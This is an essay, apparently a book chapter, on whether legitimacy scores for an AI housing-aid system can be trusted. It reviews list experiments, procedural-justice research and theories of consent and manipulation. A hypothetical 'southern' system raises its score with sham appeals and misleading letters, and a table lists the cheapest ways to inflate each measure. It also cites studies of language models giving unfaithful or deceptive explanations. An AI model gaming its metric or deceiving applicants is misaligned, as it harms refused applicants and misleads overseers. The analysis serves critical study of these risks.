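In the housing case, the 400 southern residents who appealed were trying to change the system's decisions, and had no way of knowing that nobody could. The same reasoning, which treats using official channels as an act of consent, would oddly count their appeals as consent to the system's authority.

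### When people hide what they think

An applicant waiting for a decision may suspect that the system can read the survey answers, which makes yes the safe answer. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*, hiding one's real opinion because expressing it might be dangerous. He used it to explain why the Soviet Union declined so quickly after appearing so secure. If many people are only pretending to support a government, that support can disappear as soon as they see that others are pretending too.

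Researchers try to get around respondents' fear of answering honestly with a *list experiment*. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 1,000 housing applicants into two equal groups. The first group hears three harmless statements, perhaps about food, sport and the weather. The second group hears the same three and a fourth, that the system has the right to decide who receives aid. Applicants report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

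Members of the first group agree with 700 statements between them, or 1.40 each. In the second group the total is 925, or 1.85 each. Because chance decided who went into which group, both should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who agree with those statements and s is the share who agree with the sensitive one, then

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + s) − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) = s.

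Here s is 1.85 − 1.40 = 0.45, so an estimated 45 percent of applicants privately accept the system's authority. If 58 percent had said yes when the pollster asked them directly, the estimate of preference falsification would be 58 − 45 = 13 points.

The method doesn't hide the views of people who agree with all four statements or none of them, because their total reveals whether they accept the sensitive one. Researchers therefore look for harmless statements that few people would accept or reject together. The estimates are also imprecise, because the answers to the harmless statements add random variation.

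In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in two surveys in Russia in early 2015, each of about 1,600 people. One list had three well-known politicians, and half the respondents saw it with Vladimir Putin added. In January, people supported an average of 1.11 politicians on the list without Putin and 1.92 on the list with him, which implies that 81 percent supported him. Asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The list estimate had a margin of error of about ten points in each direction, so the difference could easily have been chance, and most of Putin's support seemed to be real.

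In China the difference looked much larger. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 percent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimate was between 65 and 70 percent. When asked directly about China's system of government, 86 percent said they supported it, but the list estimate was just over 50 percent. Among people who said in June that they would not protest, only 8 percent gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but the list experiments suggested that nearly 40 percent of respondents avoided protests out of fear.

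### Does the list itself lower the answers?

When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their own work in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), they found a reason to doubt that surveys in authoritarian countries overstate support as much as these results suggest. Between November 2020 and June 2021, their list estimates of Putin's support were 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. Before concluding that Russians had become more afraid, they ran placebo tests, which used the same experiment to ask about people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, including the late leaders Fidel Castro of Cuba and Leonid Brezhnev of the Soviet Union.

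| Person | Survey in Russia | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Vladimir Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Fidel Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Fidel Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist Party presidential candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
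| Alexei Navalny, a jailed opposition leader | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

Castro and Brezhnev lost about as much support as Putin did. The most likely explanation is *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount that gets worse as a list gets longer. If fear explained the results, Russians would have to have been pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev while being open about Navalny, whom the state had just arrested. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, although they cannot rule out some falsification. They also point out that if lists deflate everyone's support, Navalny's true support was higher than the direct answers implied.

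Nobody has fully explained the deflation. Careless answers would push estimates toward 50 percent, which might account for part of the drop for Putin and Brezhnev. But Castro's estimates fell well below 50 percent, and Grudinin's started below it and dropped further.

This matters for the Chinese results because those lists used statements rather than politicians' names. When Frye and colleagues tried lists of statements in June 2022, the gap grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, about as large as the one in China. The researchers who ran the Chinese surveys describe several checks in their article, but no placebo. They also think their estimates may be too high, because people who worry about online surveillance might not trust a list either. One cannot simply subtract the Russian deflation from the Chinese figures, because the Russian interviews were face to face, and Frye and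 colleagues mention an experiment with online samples in which the error went in the opposite direction.

Other list experiments in China have found much smaller gaps. *Making the List* describes a face-to-face experiment from 2012–13 that found a gap of 4 points, and a later experiment on trust in local and central government found gaps of between 5 and 14 points. The people who ran the 2020 surveys argue that the earliest experiment gave respondents too little anonymity, partly because others could check whether some of its statements were true. Preference falsification in China is very plausible, but its size is still uncertain.

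Direct questions and list experiments both miss people who refuse to be interviewed. In the later Russian surveys, between 43 and 54 percent of those approached took part. If frightened people were more likely to refuse, both methods would overstate support.

### Sincere belief that someone has induced

A list experiment can at best reveal a difference between what people think and what they tell a pollster. Most of the southern residents who say yes are sincere. A perfect list experiment would give the same 58 percent as the direct question. It would detect a system that frightened people into saying yes, but not one that misled them.

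In the Chinese lists, college-educated people were generally more supportive of the government than people who had left school early. The researchers suggest that the party's curriculum changes may have worked, or that graduates may be grateful for a job market that favours them. These explanations have very different implications for legitimacy, especially on Williams's principle, but the lists cannot be used to distinguish between them because graduates would be answering honestly in either case.

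Information about a leader's popularity can also change how popular the leader is. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments within four Russian surveys in which changing what people heard about Putin's popularity significantly affected their own support for him. If residents of the housing city react the same way, publishing a high legitimacy score could raise the next one. A system that controlled the city's announcements could discover that this works without understanding why.

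To detect induced belief, a researcher has to compare what people believe with what actually happens. For example, they could tell a random half of the southern sample that no appeal there has ever succeeded, then measure how much their answers differ from the other half's. Measures like this can serve as a safeguard only if the system being scored does not control them. The table gives the easiest way to inflate each measure and a check that could reveal the inflation.

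| Measure | What it captures | Cheapest way to raise it without real change | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or confidence | Mostly specific support, with some loyalty mixed in | Survey more people who received what they wanted | Separate results for people who were refused |
| Court-loyalty statements | Unwillingness to weaken or abolish an institution | Get a popular figure to praise it, or drop the hardest statements | Fixed wording, and a comparison group that did not hear the praise |
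| Felt duty to obey | Readiness to obey, whatever the reason | Make resistance look dangerous or pointless | Questions about *why* people would obey |
| Judgements of lawfulness, fairness and effectiveness | The authority's reputation for good conduct | Describe good conduct that the public cannot check | Recordings or case files, compared with the ratings |
| Index of attitudes and behaviour | Opinions combined with participation and compliance | Compel or pressure people to take part | Participation rates where taking part is voluntary |
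| List experiment | Private agreement, with a possible error from the method | Mislead people so that they agree sincerely | Telling a random half the facts and asking again |

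## Fair procedures and procedures that feel fair

Both versions of the housing system raised their scores with an appeal, though only the northern appeal could change a decision. Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying why an appeal might make people more willing to accept a refusal. They study *procedural justice*, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. Much of the research concerns *voice*, the chance to state one's view to the decision maker. If people respond to voice because it can change the decision, a system has to offer a real appeal to get the benefit, but if they respond almost as well to *sham voice*, which cannot affect the decision, the system can get most of the benefit without a real appeal.

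### Why losers accept decisions

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s. They distinguished *process control*, influence over the evidence and arguments a decision maker hears, from *decision control*, influence over the result. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both. If they bring in a mediator, they give up some process control but can still refuse any settlement. In a trial with a lawyer on each side, they keep process control and hand the decision to a judge. If an official investigates the dispute and rules on it alone, they have neither.

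Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and various ways of settling them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that the descriptions avoided words like "lawyer" and "judge", so the students could not simply pick the courts they knew. A strong majority still chose the procedure with an advocate for each side as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges do most of the investigating. Thibaut and Walker explained the preference as practical, because presenting your own case is the best remaining way to win when somebody else will decide.

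In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, whose result either side could reject. Officials expected to save time by avoiding trials, but few of these cases had ever gone to trial. The program mostly drew people away from private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. Cases took longer, and more ended in a hearing. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down.

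People accept a decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose. Researchers call this the *fair process effect*. MacCoun describes a study of civil cases in US federal courts, where litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing had been (a standardized coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). A review of 45 studies found that people's views of the procedure typically matter most when the outcome is bad. In the housing case, the procedure would therefore matter most to the applicants the system refuses.

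Tom Tyler, who developed the standard measure of the duty to obey, and his fellow psychologist Allan Lind offered another explanation. People gain a great deal from belonging to a group, but its leaders could neglect or exploit them. They therefore take the way an authority treats them as a clue to whether it is neutral, can be trusted and sees them as full members. An official who listens politely reassures them on these points even when refusing their request. Some of the evidence fits this theory well. Fair treatment affects people more when they identify with the group concerned, and it has less effect on members of minorities who feel little attachment to the wider society.

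People still value voice partly for practical reasons, though. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014), 129 students entered a creativity contest that half of them would supposedly win. Some wrote a case for why their ideas were more creative than other people's, while the rest wrote about their home towns. Those who had argued their case were more confident of winning, although letting everyone do so could not increase the number of winners. Across the paper's two experiments, these raised hopes explained only part of why voice made the contest seem fairer. A city without enough money to subsidize every applicant could likewise make them all more hopeful by offering an appeal, without granting any more subsidies.

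### Voice after the decision

In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how much of the effect depends on real influence. They had 179 students do a simulated job and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions, which differed in how an experimenter set a goal for the amount of work. Some students had no chance to comment on the goal. Others heard the experimenter announce a demanding goal and say that it was final before he asked for their opinions. After listening, he repeated the goal in what the researchers called "a calm and reassuring tone". The remaining students heard the same goal as a tentative proposal and gave their opinions, and the experimenter then set a goal closer to what they had asked for.

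| What the students experienced | Fairness rating (out of 5) | Felt control |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| Voice after a final decision | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Voice before the decision | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Letting students speak before the decision raised the fairness rating from 2.43 to 3.70, a gain of 1.27 points. Students given a sham voice spoke just after the experimenter had told them that nothing they said would change the goal. Their rating was still 3.15, a gain of 0.72 points. Sham voice therefore produced 57 percent of the gain in the fairness rating, and it produced 53 percent of the gain in felt control.

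The comparison may overstate the value of influence. Students who spoke before the decision also appeared to win a lower goal, so part of their additional 0.55 points could be relief about the workload. Hildreth and colleagues point out that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect it, which could bias the comparison the other way. If some of the students doubted that the decision was final, the experiment overstates how much people value voice they know to be useless.

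A student doing an hour of extra work also has much less at stake than a family that needs help with its rent, and less time to find out what happened to any comments they made. Still, the experimenter didn't hide that the students' input made no difference. Lind and colleagues expected the effect to be more common where a decision maker does hide this, and they suspected that such concealment happens more often in real life than openly useless consultation. The southern letters, which invite appeals without revealing that none can succeed, are an example.

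### Do people notice fair treatment?

Even if sham voice can raise ratings, an authority could still have a good reason to behave well if people notice and give it credit. For a long time, most researchers assumed that people do. In surveys, people who said the police had treated them more fairly were also more likely to say they trusted the police. But both answers came from the same person, and the surveys did not record what the officers had done.

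*Mirage of Police Reform* (Worden and McLean, 2017) compares citizens' interview answers about 411 police encounters in Schenectady, New York, with recordings of those encounters. The interviews usually took place within a few weeks of the encounter. Trained observers used the video and audio to score how each officer behaved. They scored fair conduct, such as listening or explaining a decision, separately from unfair conduct, such as disrespect, because an officer can patiently explain an arrest and also insult the suspect.

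The citizens' ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with fair conduct and −0.31 with unfair conduct. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that each kind of conduct accounted for, which was about 2 percent for fair conduct and about 10 percent for unfair conduct. All of Worden and McLean's measures of fair and unfair conduct together explained no more than 12 percent.

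Most of the mismatches favoured the police. When officers showed little procedural justice, half the citizens still put them in the highest category. In more than 40 percent of all encounters, the citizen's rating was high or very high while the observers' score was low or moderate. The reverse happened in 7 percent. One man gave high ratings to officers who had shouted at him to come over, handcuffed him, searched him and put him on his knees, but he had been drinking and may not have remembered much. A woman gave very low ratings to officers who had arrested her after a fight with her former partner, even though they had listened to her, explained the law, sympathized with her and let her change her clothes.

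Worden and McLean tentatively suggest that many people judge an encounter by their existing opinion of the police. They acknowledge that errors in both sets of measurements probably hide part of the relationship, but doubt that it is strong enough to support the usual advice that officers can create legitimacy by treating people fairly. Some of what officers did still affected ratings. Searches without consent lowered them sharply, even after the researchers accounted for how fairly the officers had behaved.

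Citizens' satisfaction with the police depended much more on their perceptions than on the officers' conduct. The officers' observed behaviour explained at most 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and adding citizens' own ratings of fairness increased this to 78 percent. Some of that increase probably reflects people giving consistent answers within one interview. But if developers trained a system on answers like these, the easiest way for it to raise its score would be to change what people thought of the procedure.

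### Three attempts to make policing fairer

Recordings cannot settle what would happen if the police changed how they treat everyone, because officers may behave differently with people who already dislike them, but trials can come closer. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Queensland, Australia, that randomly divided 60 roadside breath-testing operations into two groups. In half of the operations, officers followed a script in which they greeted drivers, explained the operation, invited questions and thanked the driver for something such as wearing a seatbelt. The script lengthened the average stop from less than half a minute to 97 seconds.

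Drivers who heard the script were more satisfied with the police by 0.18 standard deviations, slightly less than the conventional threshold for a small effect. They were also 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. The police did not change whom they stopped or what happened to anyone who failed the test, so the whole improvement came from about a minute of courtesy. The evidence is weak because only about 13 percent of drivers returned the survey.

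Attempts to repeat the result elsewhere have mostly disappointed. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a trial in Scotland that gave traffic officers a checklist of messages to include in each stop and a leaflet to hand out. Drivers in the test group trusted the officers less and were less satisfied with them than drivers in the control group. The trial had no significant effect on trust in the police in general or on perceived legitimacy. Scottish officers had already been explaining stops and trying to build rapport, so the checklist may have got in the way of a natural conversation. Misunderstandings within the force also seem to have disrupted the trial. A similar experiment in Turkey improved drivers' opinions of the stop, but not of traffic police in general.

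All these trials changed only a script or a checklist. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a 40-hour course in procedural justice on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers assigned half the streets to officers who had taken the course and half to officers with only standard training. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course then rode along on 129 shifts.

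The course led officers to give people more voice and to be more neutral and respectful. Trained officers were disrespectful much less often and made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets fell by 14 percent relative to the other streets. In door-to-door and telephone surveys, residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force. But answers to more general questions, about whether the police treated people fairly and were legitimate, hardly differed between the two groups of streets.

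Weisburd and colleagues suggest that residents were still meeting untrained officers, who answered many of the emergency calls. The trained officers provided 49 to 61 percent of police time on their streets. The researchers could also have missed a small benefit, because they designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Their estimates for legitimacy were about half that size, slightly negative for policing on the resident's own street and slightly positive for the whole city.

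These results suggest that a legitimacy score may not reward real change. If a city had used such a score to choose between the two kinds of policing, the score would have given it almost no reason to prefer the trained officers, even though they were more respectful, arrested fewer people and had less crime on their streets. Answers to specific questions about harassment and force showed an improvement that answers to the general questions did not. The pollsters in the housing example ask a very general question.

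### Fair treatment as a way to pacify people

MacCoun describes a lawsuit in which the lawyers for both sides had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge staged one for her. He wore his robe, as if for a trial, and had her give her account from the witness chair in a courtroom with no jury or audience. She then agreed to the settlement. The lawyers had worked out the terms before she spoke, and the judge was not going to rule on anything she said.

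Some critics think research on procedural justice teaches authorities to make procedures feel fair without making them fairer. Ronald Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about companies that invite employees to take part in decisions. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, and he argued that management can give employees a limited say to win their loyalty without giving up anything important. In the 1950s, the sociologist Erving Goffman had described a similar tactic among confidence tricksters, who left an accomplice behind to console the victim so that he would accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought the complaints departments of shops did much the same job.

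The psychologist Dennis Fox makes the broadest version of the criticism in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (1999). Fox argues that procedures that look fair often are not, and that even a technically fair procedure can have a predetermined outcome. Fox also accuses researchers of going from finding that people care about procedures to advising that they *should* care about them, partly because just outcomes are hard to define. The result is what Marxists call false consciousness, mistaken beliefs that help keep people in a bad position.

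This can sound patronizing, as if scholars understood ordinary people's interests better than the people themselves. Fox thinks the objection is worth noting but does not refute the idea. MacCoun suggests that researchers can avoid the objection by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works, which does not require deciding which outcomes are just. Lind, Kanfer and Earley made this comparison when they asked students how much control they had, and those in the sham condition reported control that the experimenter had denied them. By the same test, southern residents who believe that an appeal can succeed are mistaken, whatever one thinks of the city's rules for allocating aid.

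The test does not show that everyone who loses and accepts the result has been wronged. A refused applicant in the north may accept the result because a case officer has reviewed the file afresh and found no mistake. When a city can't help everyone, it is good if the people it turns away can accept the decision without feeling humiliated. Fox would probably reply that even this appeal does political harm, because residents who are satisfied with the procedure put less pressure on the council to fund more subsidies. That is a serious objection to how much money the council provides, but the northern residents have not been misled about their appeal.

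### When courtesy fails

Sham voice can leave people more dissatisfied than having no voice at all, because they come to see the procedure as rigged. This is called the *frustration effect*. According to Fox, Cohen thought it could happen in companies, where employees can easily see that the managers who ask for their views have an interest in ignoring them. He thought it generally didn't happen in courts, because people see judges as neutral.

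An AI system may be closer to a court than to a company in this respect, since people tend to regard a computer's output as objective. Frustration would then depend on whether the bias became visible. An applicant in the south sees one rejected appeal, which is also the usual result of an honest procedure, as 310 of the 400 northern appeals failed too. Only someone who saw all 400 southern results would know that every appeal there failed.

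Moral convictions can also outweigh a fair procedure. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how carefully the court had behaved. In another of Skitka's studies, people's strong moral beliefs were better than their opinions of a court's or legislature's procedures at predicting whether they would accept its decision. MacCoun finds this hard to reconcile with the research on litigants, who presumably feel just as strongly about their own cases and yet respond to fair treatment. In the housing city, a resident who thinks it wrong to refuse any family with a newborn might not forgive the system even if it sends a kind letter. Most people in the polling sample have never seen a case that would provoke such a reaction.

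Lind and the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos argued that people use the fairness of a procedure to fill gaps in what they know. In their experiments, voice mattered less when participants already knew whether an authority was trustworthy, or what other people had received. Courtesy should therefore have the most effect on residents who know the least about the system's decisions, a group that includes most of the southern sample.

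It is less clear that an authority can gain much by simply announcing that its procedures are fair. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak told some survey respondents that the US Supreme Court was scrupulous about procedure, and this had no effect on how legitimate they thought the Court was. MacCoun sees this as a weak test of whether fair procedures matter, because Mondak could change only the description of the Court and not its behaviour. For the same reason, it is a rather good test of whether a description alone can change perceptions. Applicants in the southern version fill in a form and receive a personal reply, which is more persuasive than a description.

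In Schenectady, unfair treatment moved ratings more than fair treatment did. An authority scored on such ratings would have a good reason to stop insulting people, which would give them some protection, but little reason to make its appeals work. A language model can write thousands of letters without being rude, and it never needs to search anyone, so a system under this pressure would probably learn to be very polite. Applicants would not feel insulted by a useless appeal unless they discovered that it was useless.

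### Explanations that do not explain

People who receive an automated decision often get a written explanation instead of a hearing. A good explanation makes the procedure fairer because it lets them check whether the system treated them like everyone else and see what they could dispute. But an explanation that does neither may still make the decision easier to accept.

The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed this in 1978 by having people ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When they had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 percent of those asked agreed. A real reason, that they were in a rush, raised this to 94 percent, and an empty one, that they had to make copies, raised it to 93 percent. But when they had twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. People seem to have paid more attention when the favour meant a longer wait, which suggests that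 a refused applicant will read an explanation more critically than a resident who only hears about it.

Malin Eiband and colleagues later applied the idea to computers in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), which tested a program that recommended meals. Explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. However, choosing a meal is a low-stakes decision, like letting someone with five pages go first.

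An explanation can also contain plenty of information and still mislead. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) studied this in *"How do I fool you?"* with a bail-decision program that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the program's decisions but cited features correlated with race and gender instead of race and gender themselves. Participants with legal training were much more willing to trust the program after reading these explanations than after reading ones that revealed its use of race and gender. An auditor who checked only whether an explanation correctly predicted the program's decisions could have approved the misleading version.

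Lakkaraju and Bastani built their misleading explanations on purpose, but language models can produce them without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did, although explanations with faulty logic were less convincing.

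In the housing system, a misleading explanation would undermine appeals as well as improve the survey results. Suppose the system refuses an applicant largely because of her postcode but writes that her income is slightly too high. She may think the decision reasonable and not appeal. If she does appeal, she will send in payslips, and even an honest case officer in the north might check her income without looking at the real reason for the refusal.

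## Valid consent, persuasion and manufactured consent

Suppose the applicant whom the system refused because of her postcode believes the letter saying it was because of her income. At the next survey she says that the system has the right to decide who receives aid, and her answer counts as much as anyone's. Pollsters have little reason to ask why she gave that answer, but doctors and lawyers ask how a patient came to consent, because operating without valid consent can be assault.

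### What makes a yes count

Medical ethics and law usually set four conditions for valid consent. People must have the relevant information, be competent to understand and weigh it, agree voluntarily, and have a real option to refuse. EU data protection law sets a similar standard for websites that want to track their visitors. It calls for "a clear affirmative act" that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, *(Un)informed Consent*, 2019).

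Any of these conditions can fail while the record still shows a yes. The applicant with the misleading letter lacks information. A court may refuse to enforce a contract signed by someone too drunk to be competent, even though the signature looks much like a sober one. A housing system could get approvals from people whose judgment is similarly impaired if it learned to ask late at night, when people in temporary accommodation are exhausted. An applicant who says yes for fear that a no would count against them has not agreed voluntarily. And if a form's only button is labelled "I accept", the applicant has no way to refuse.

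Forms of that last kind were common on the web. Utz and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 cookie notices from popular websites in the EU in August 2018. About 86 percent had either no button for making a choice or only one for agreeing, even in their settings menus.

A resident who says yes to a pollster reports an opinion and gives the system no new permission. But that opinion is good evidence about the system only if it meets much the same conditions as valid consent.

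### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She could point out that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are *rational persuasion*, because she gives her staff reasons they can weigh and leaves the choice to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, that is *coercion*, which removes every acceptable option but one. If she has no power to fire anyone, the threat is *deception*, because it works by giving the staff a false belief.

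Coercion leaves people's judgement intact and depends on it. The staff have to understand the threat and see that staying is their only acceptable option, and afterwards they can explain why they stayed. *Manipulation* interferes with judgement. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence on someone's decisions, usually through a weakness such as a common bias or a feeling of guilt.

On this definition, deception is one form of manipulation, but people can also manipulate others with true statements. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who worries about gaining weight but plans to spend the evening drinking, despite agreeing that this is a bad idea. Knowing this, friends post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. The friends have still manipulated the person, who did not know that anyone was trying to change the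 plan.

An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may not know how it affects them, but they correctly assume that a health authority put it there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the same picture would be manipulative, because it would exploit an assumption that people normally have good reason to make. The southern letters exploit a similar assumption, that an institution inviting appeals can change its decisions.

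Some philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Anne Barnhill gives blatant guilt trips as an example. Robert Noggle argues that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ought to be, whether or not the target notices. Susser and colleagues reply that when someone sees through a guilt trip, it is coercion if they cannot resist it, and persuasion by a bad reason if they can resist but don't.

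That reply is too simple, because a man may see that his mother is making him feel guilty and still find that the guilt crowds out everything else he meant to consider. It would be odd to call this either coercion or rational persuasion. An AI system could do something similar without hiding anything, for example by sending letters that dwell on the families who would lose their places if the reader appealed.

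### Can a system manipulate without intentions?

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide manipulation into four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. The incentive alone does not make the system manipulative, because it may never learn to influence them. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, a view close to that of Susser and colleagues.

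Harm is harder to include. One approach compares people with how they would have been without the influence, but somebody has to decide what "without" means. For a program that recommends news, it could mean random stories, a competitor's recommendations or no recommendations at all. Some programs are also supposed to change people, such as software that chooses mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change its pupils' beliefs. Susser and colleagues avoid these problems by not requiring a harmful outcome, so the friends who posted the articles count as manipulators even though they helped the drinker.

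Susser and colleagues do require intent for manipulation. They argue that people expect accidents and habits to affect their decisions, but do not expect anyone to meddle secretly with those decisions. If the southern version has no intentions, its letters would not be manipulation on this account, however misleading they were.

Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that does not require a mind. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which suggests a practical test of whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

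Suppose the polling firm stopped surveying anyone who had received a letter from the southern version or heard about one. A system that planned its letters around the survey would stop writing them as soon as it learned of the change. The southern version might carry on until the engineers retrained it, and then write fewer because the letters no longer earned reward. In that case, the quarterly retraining responds to the survey, while the system writing the letters only follows habits it learned earlier. Carroll and colleagues suspect something similar could happen with recommender systems. Even if each version optimizes only short-term results, a company's repeated retraining and adjustment could favour long-term manipulation that increases profits.

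The source of the adaptation hardly matters when deciding whether someone's acceptance is valid. A patient who agrees to the wrong operation because a clerk mixed up two files has not validly consented, although nobody meant to mislead them. Intent matters more for blame, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how they achieve it. Engineers who retrain a system every quarter without checking why its score rose might fit that description.

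A mistake can raise approval without being manufactured consent. For example, a clerk might accidentally print the wrong success rate for appeals, and this might make residents think better of the system. The southern letters are different because retraining kept them for their effect on the score, and that selection can take the place of a manipulator's intention.

### Shaping what people believe

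The three main ways to manufacture consent are to change what people believe, change how they encounter the choice, and invent people who supposedly agree. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers who use the first method. Most twentieth-century dictators relied on fear, but an informational autocrat leads citizens to believe, "rationally but incorrectly", that he is competent and public-spirited.

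In Guriev and Treisman's model, a small educated elite can tell whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to judge by its living standards and what it hears. An incompetent ruler can spend money on censoring the elite or buying its silence, and can blame a bad economy on outside forces. The public may reason well from the evidence that reaches it. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew won over shareholders in the main media companies, and the companies' supposedly independent boards then did the censoring for him.

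To find out whether this kind of rule has spread, Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a nondemocracy. Political killings exceeded ten per year under 62 percent of those who took office in the 1980s and 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who had first won power in an election rose from 14 percent in the 1970s group to 56 percent in the 2000s group. The share of elections in nondemocracies with allegations of media bias in favour of the ruler rose from 35 percent in the early 1990s to 58 percent in 2012.

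Dictators' speeches changed as well. Words about violence made up 1.41 percent of the public speeches of seven overt dictators, including Stalin and Franco. The figure was 0.51 percent for five informational autocrats, close to the 0.65 percent for six democratic leaders.

Guriev and Treisman then used Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017 to look for signs that the public knew less than the elite. They used a university degree as a rough measure of who belonged to the elite. In countries with a free press, graduates and other citizens gave similar answers about whether the media had a lot of freedom. As actual press freedom fell, graduates became less likely than others to say that the media were free, and the gap reached almost 8 percentage points. In authoritarian states, graduates also approved less of their leaders, even though they were more satisfied with their own lives.

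We would expect this if rulers were hiding censorship from the public. But eight points is a modest gap, so either many graduates were also deceived or many other citizens were not. Graduates may also disapprove of autocrats because they care more about freedom rather than because they know more, though that would not easily explain why they disagree with other citizens about the facts. Graduates are also less approving than other citizens in flawed democracies. And in the Chinese list experiments, graduates tended to be more supportive of the government.

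The method works only while the public doesn't notice it. Guriev and Treisman cite research on China by Roberts, who found that blocking a website encourages people to look for a way around the block, while making the site slightly harder to find does not. The southern appeals process has the same advantage, because residents would have had something to protest about if the system had abolished appeals.

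### Shaping the choice

A designer can also change how people encounter a choice without changing their beliefs. Over four months, Utz and colleagues showed 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site different versions of a cookie notice. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a checkbox for each. The site rotated the versions, so visitors didn't choose which one they saw.

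| | Accepted everything when the boxes started empty | Accepted everything when the boxes started ticked |
|---|---|---|
| The shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 sites using Cookiebot, a supplier of cookie notices | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The percentages cover only visitors who accepted or declined everything, and many visitors ignored the notice. The Cookiebot figures show the same pattern across about three million decisions, but they are not from an experiment, because each site's owner chose the design.

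Both columns mostly reflect the designer's choice of default rather than people's real opinions. Visitors typically submitted these notices within eight seconds, and most left the boxes as they found them. An untouched box is therefore poor evidence of a considered refusal if it was empty, or of agreement if it was ticked.

Some visitors also did not know that they could refuse. Of 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to behave as if they had accepted. The site actually respected the choice to decline. The respondents were a tiny, self-selected fraction of the visitors, so the proportions may not be typical. Utz and colleagues did not ask visitors for consent before the experiment, partly because they expected most people to ignore the request.

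The theory that manipulation is hidden influence doesn't easily account for a pre-ticked box, since the box is in plain view. The conditions of valid consent handle it more easily, because leaving a box ticked is not a clear affirmative act. The housing system could add a pre-ticked box to its application form saying that the applicant trusts the system to decide. If the city counted those ticks towards the legitimacy score, the score could rise overnight without the system making any false statements.

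### Fabricating voices

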